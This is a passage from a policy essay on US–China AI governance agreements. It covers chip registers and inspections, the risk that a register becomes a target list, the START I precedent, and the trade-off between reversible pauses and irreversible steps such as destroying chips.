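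The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related complaint, that Plan A explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's computing power but has no procedures for making decisions. This omission is serious because a killswitch lets a government respond to a violation, but the two sides also need an agreed way to decide whether one has happened.

### Inspection data and the threat of force

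The MIRI draft allows Protective Actions even against a country that has left the agreement. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members agree not to treat a measured attack as an act of aggression. A nuclear-armed country seems very unlikely to keep that promise after someone has bombed its data centres.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran as a precedent. But those attacks left the IAEA unable to locate Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on data centres could similarly leave other governments unsure how many chips had survived, and copies of the model weights might be stored in another city.

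The draft's own rules would make such an attack easier to plan, because the chip register used for inspections could also serve as a target list in a crisis. Each country must register the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days. The agreement's technical staff must pass everything they learn to the United States and China. The authors say that chips gathered in fewer places are easier to watch and to disable.

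The START I treaty of 1991 is a precedent for sharing such information. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic arms. But each country could still have retaliated after losing every listed site, because it had missile submarines at sea. A country whose AI industry occupied a few dozen buildings would have no such reserve.

The register would add little risk for the largest data centres, since satellites can already find them. Details such as which substation powers a building or where its cooling pumps are would be more sensitive. Inspectors don't need these details to count chips, so the rules could keep them out of their reports. A country could also hand over an encrypted register and reveal only the entries that inspectors chose to check. It could not change the other entries afterwards without leaving evidence, and inspectors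 would never see the full list. The draft includes neither measure, and the second would conflict with its rule that the United States and China receive everything.

### Reversible steps first, or irreversible ones

Reversible steps are the only ones that governments seem likely to take soon. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their full agreement does not exist, and sketch a slower route. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most powerful systems, and warn each other before large training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after testing ways to monitor compliance. A government could abandon any of the early steps without losing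 much, which makes them easier to accept.

Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious. If talks then failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan works only because a pause is easy to reverse. But if American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead, a one-sided pause would use up the whole lead in that time, and China could gain by letting the talks drag on.

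Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. His objection applies much more strongly to a long one-sided pause than to a short one with a review date.

The main argument for demanding irreversible steps early is that AI development is hard to reverse. A government can end a pause at any time, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. Scher and colleagues warn that if companies train dangerous models before an agreement takes effect, inspectors will have to monitor how people use those models as well as how companies train new ones. More chips also spread around the world with each year of preliminary steps. Even Scher and colleagues' timetable for registering chips, which starts with the largest data centres and takes two years to reach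 the smallest clusters, would give a government time to hide some of them.

Destroying chips would also provide security that monitoring can't. If a country had few chips and no way to make more, its rivals would have years of warning even after it expelled every inspector.

But a government would have to trust its rival a great deal to destroy chips first. Iran secretly bought spare tubes before it disabled the Arak reactor, and a country under similar pressure might destroy a million chips in public and hide 100,000. Scher and colleagues don't require destruction because they think governments can track chips well enough to keep using them safely. That judgement is risky if a government can end monitoring as easily as Iran did, but otherwise reasonable.

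It is probably better to exchange concessions that take about the same time to undo. The buyer could admit inspectors and pause training runs in return for three-month chip permits. The seller can't take back chip-making machines, so it should trade them only for something equally durable, such as locks that have survived serious attempts to break them or the supervised destruction of chips. If the buyer expelled the inspectors, it would lose its next shipment of chips within three months, and the seller would not have given up anything it still needed as leverage.
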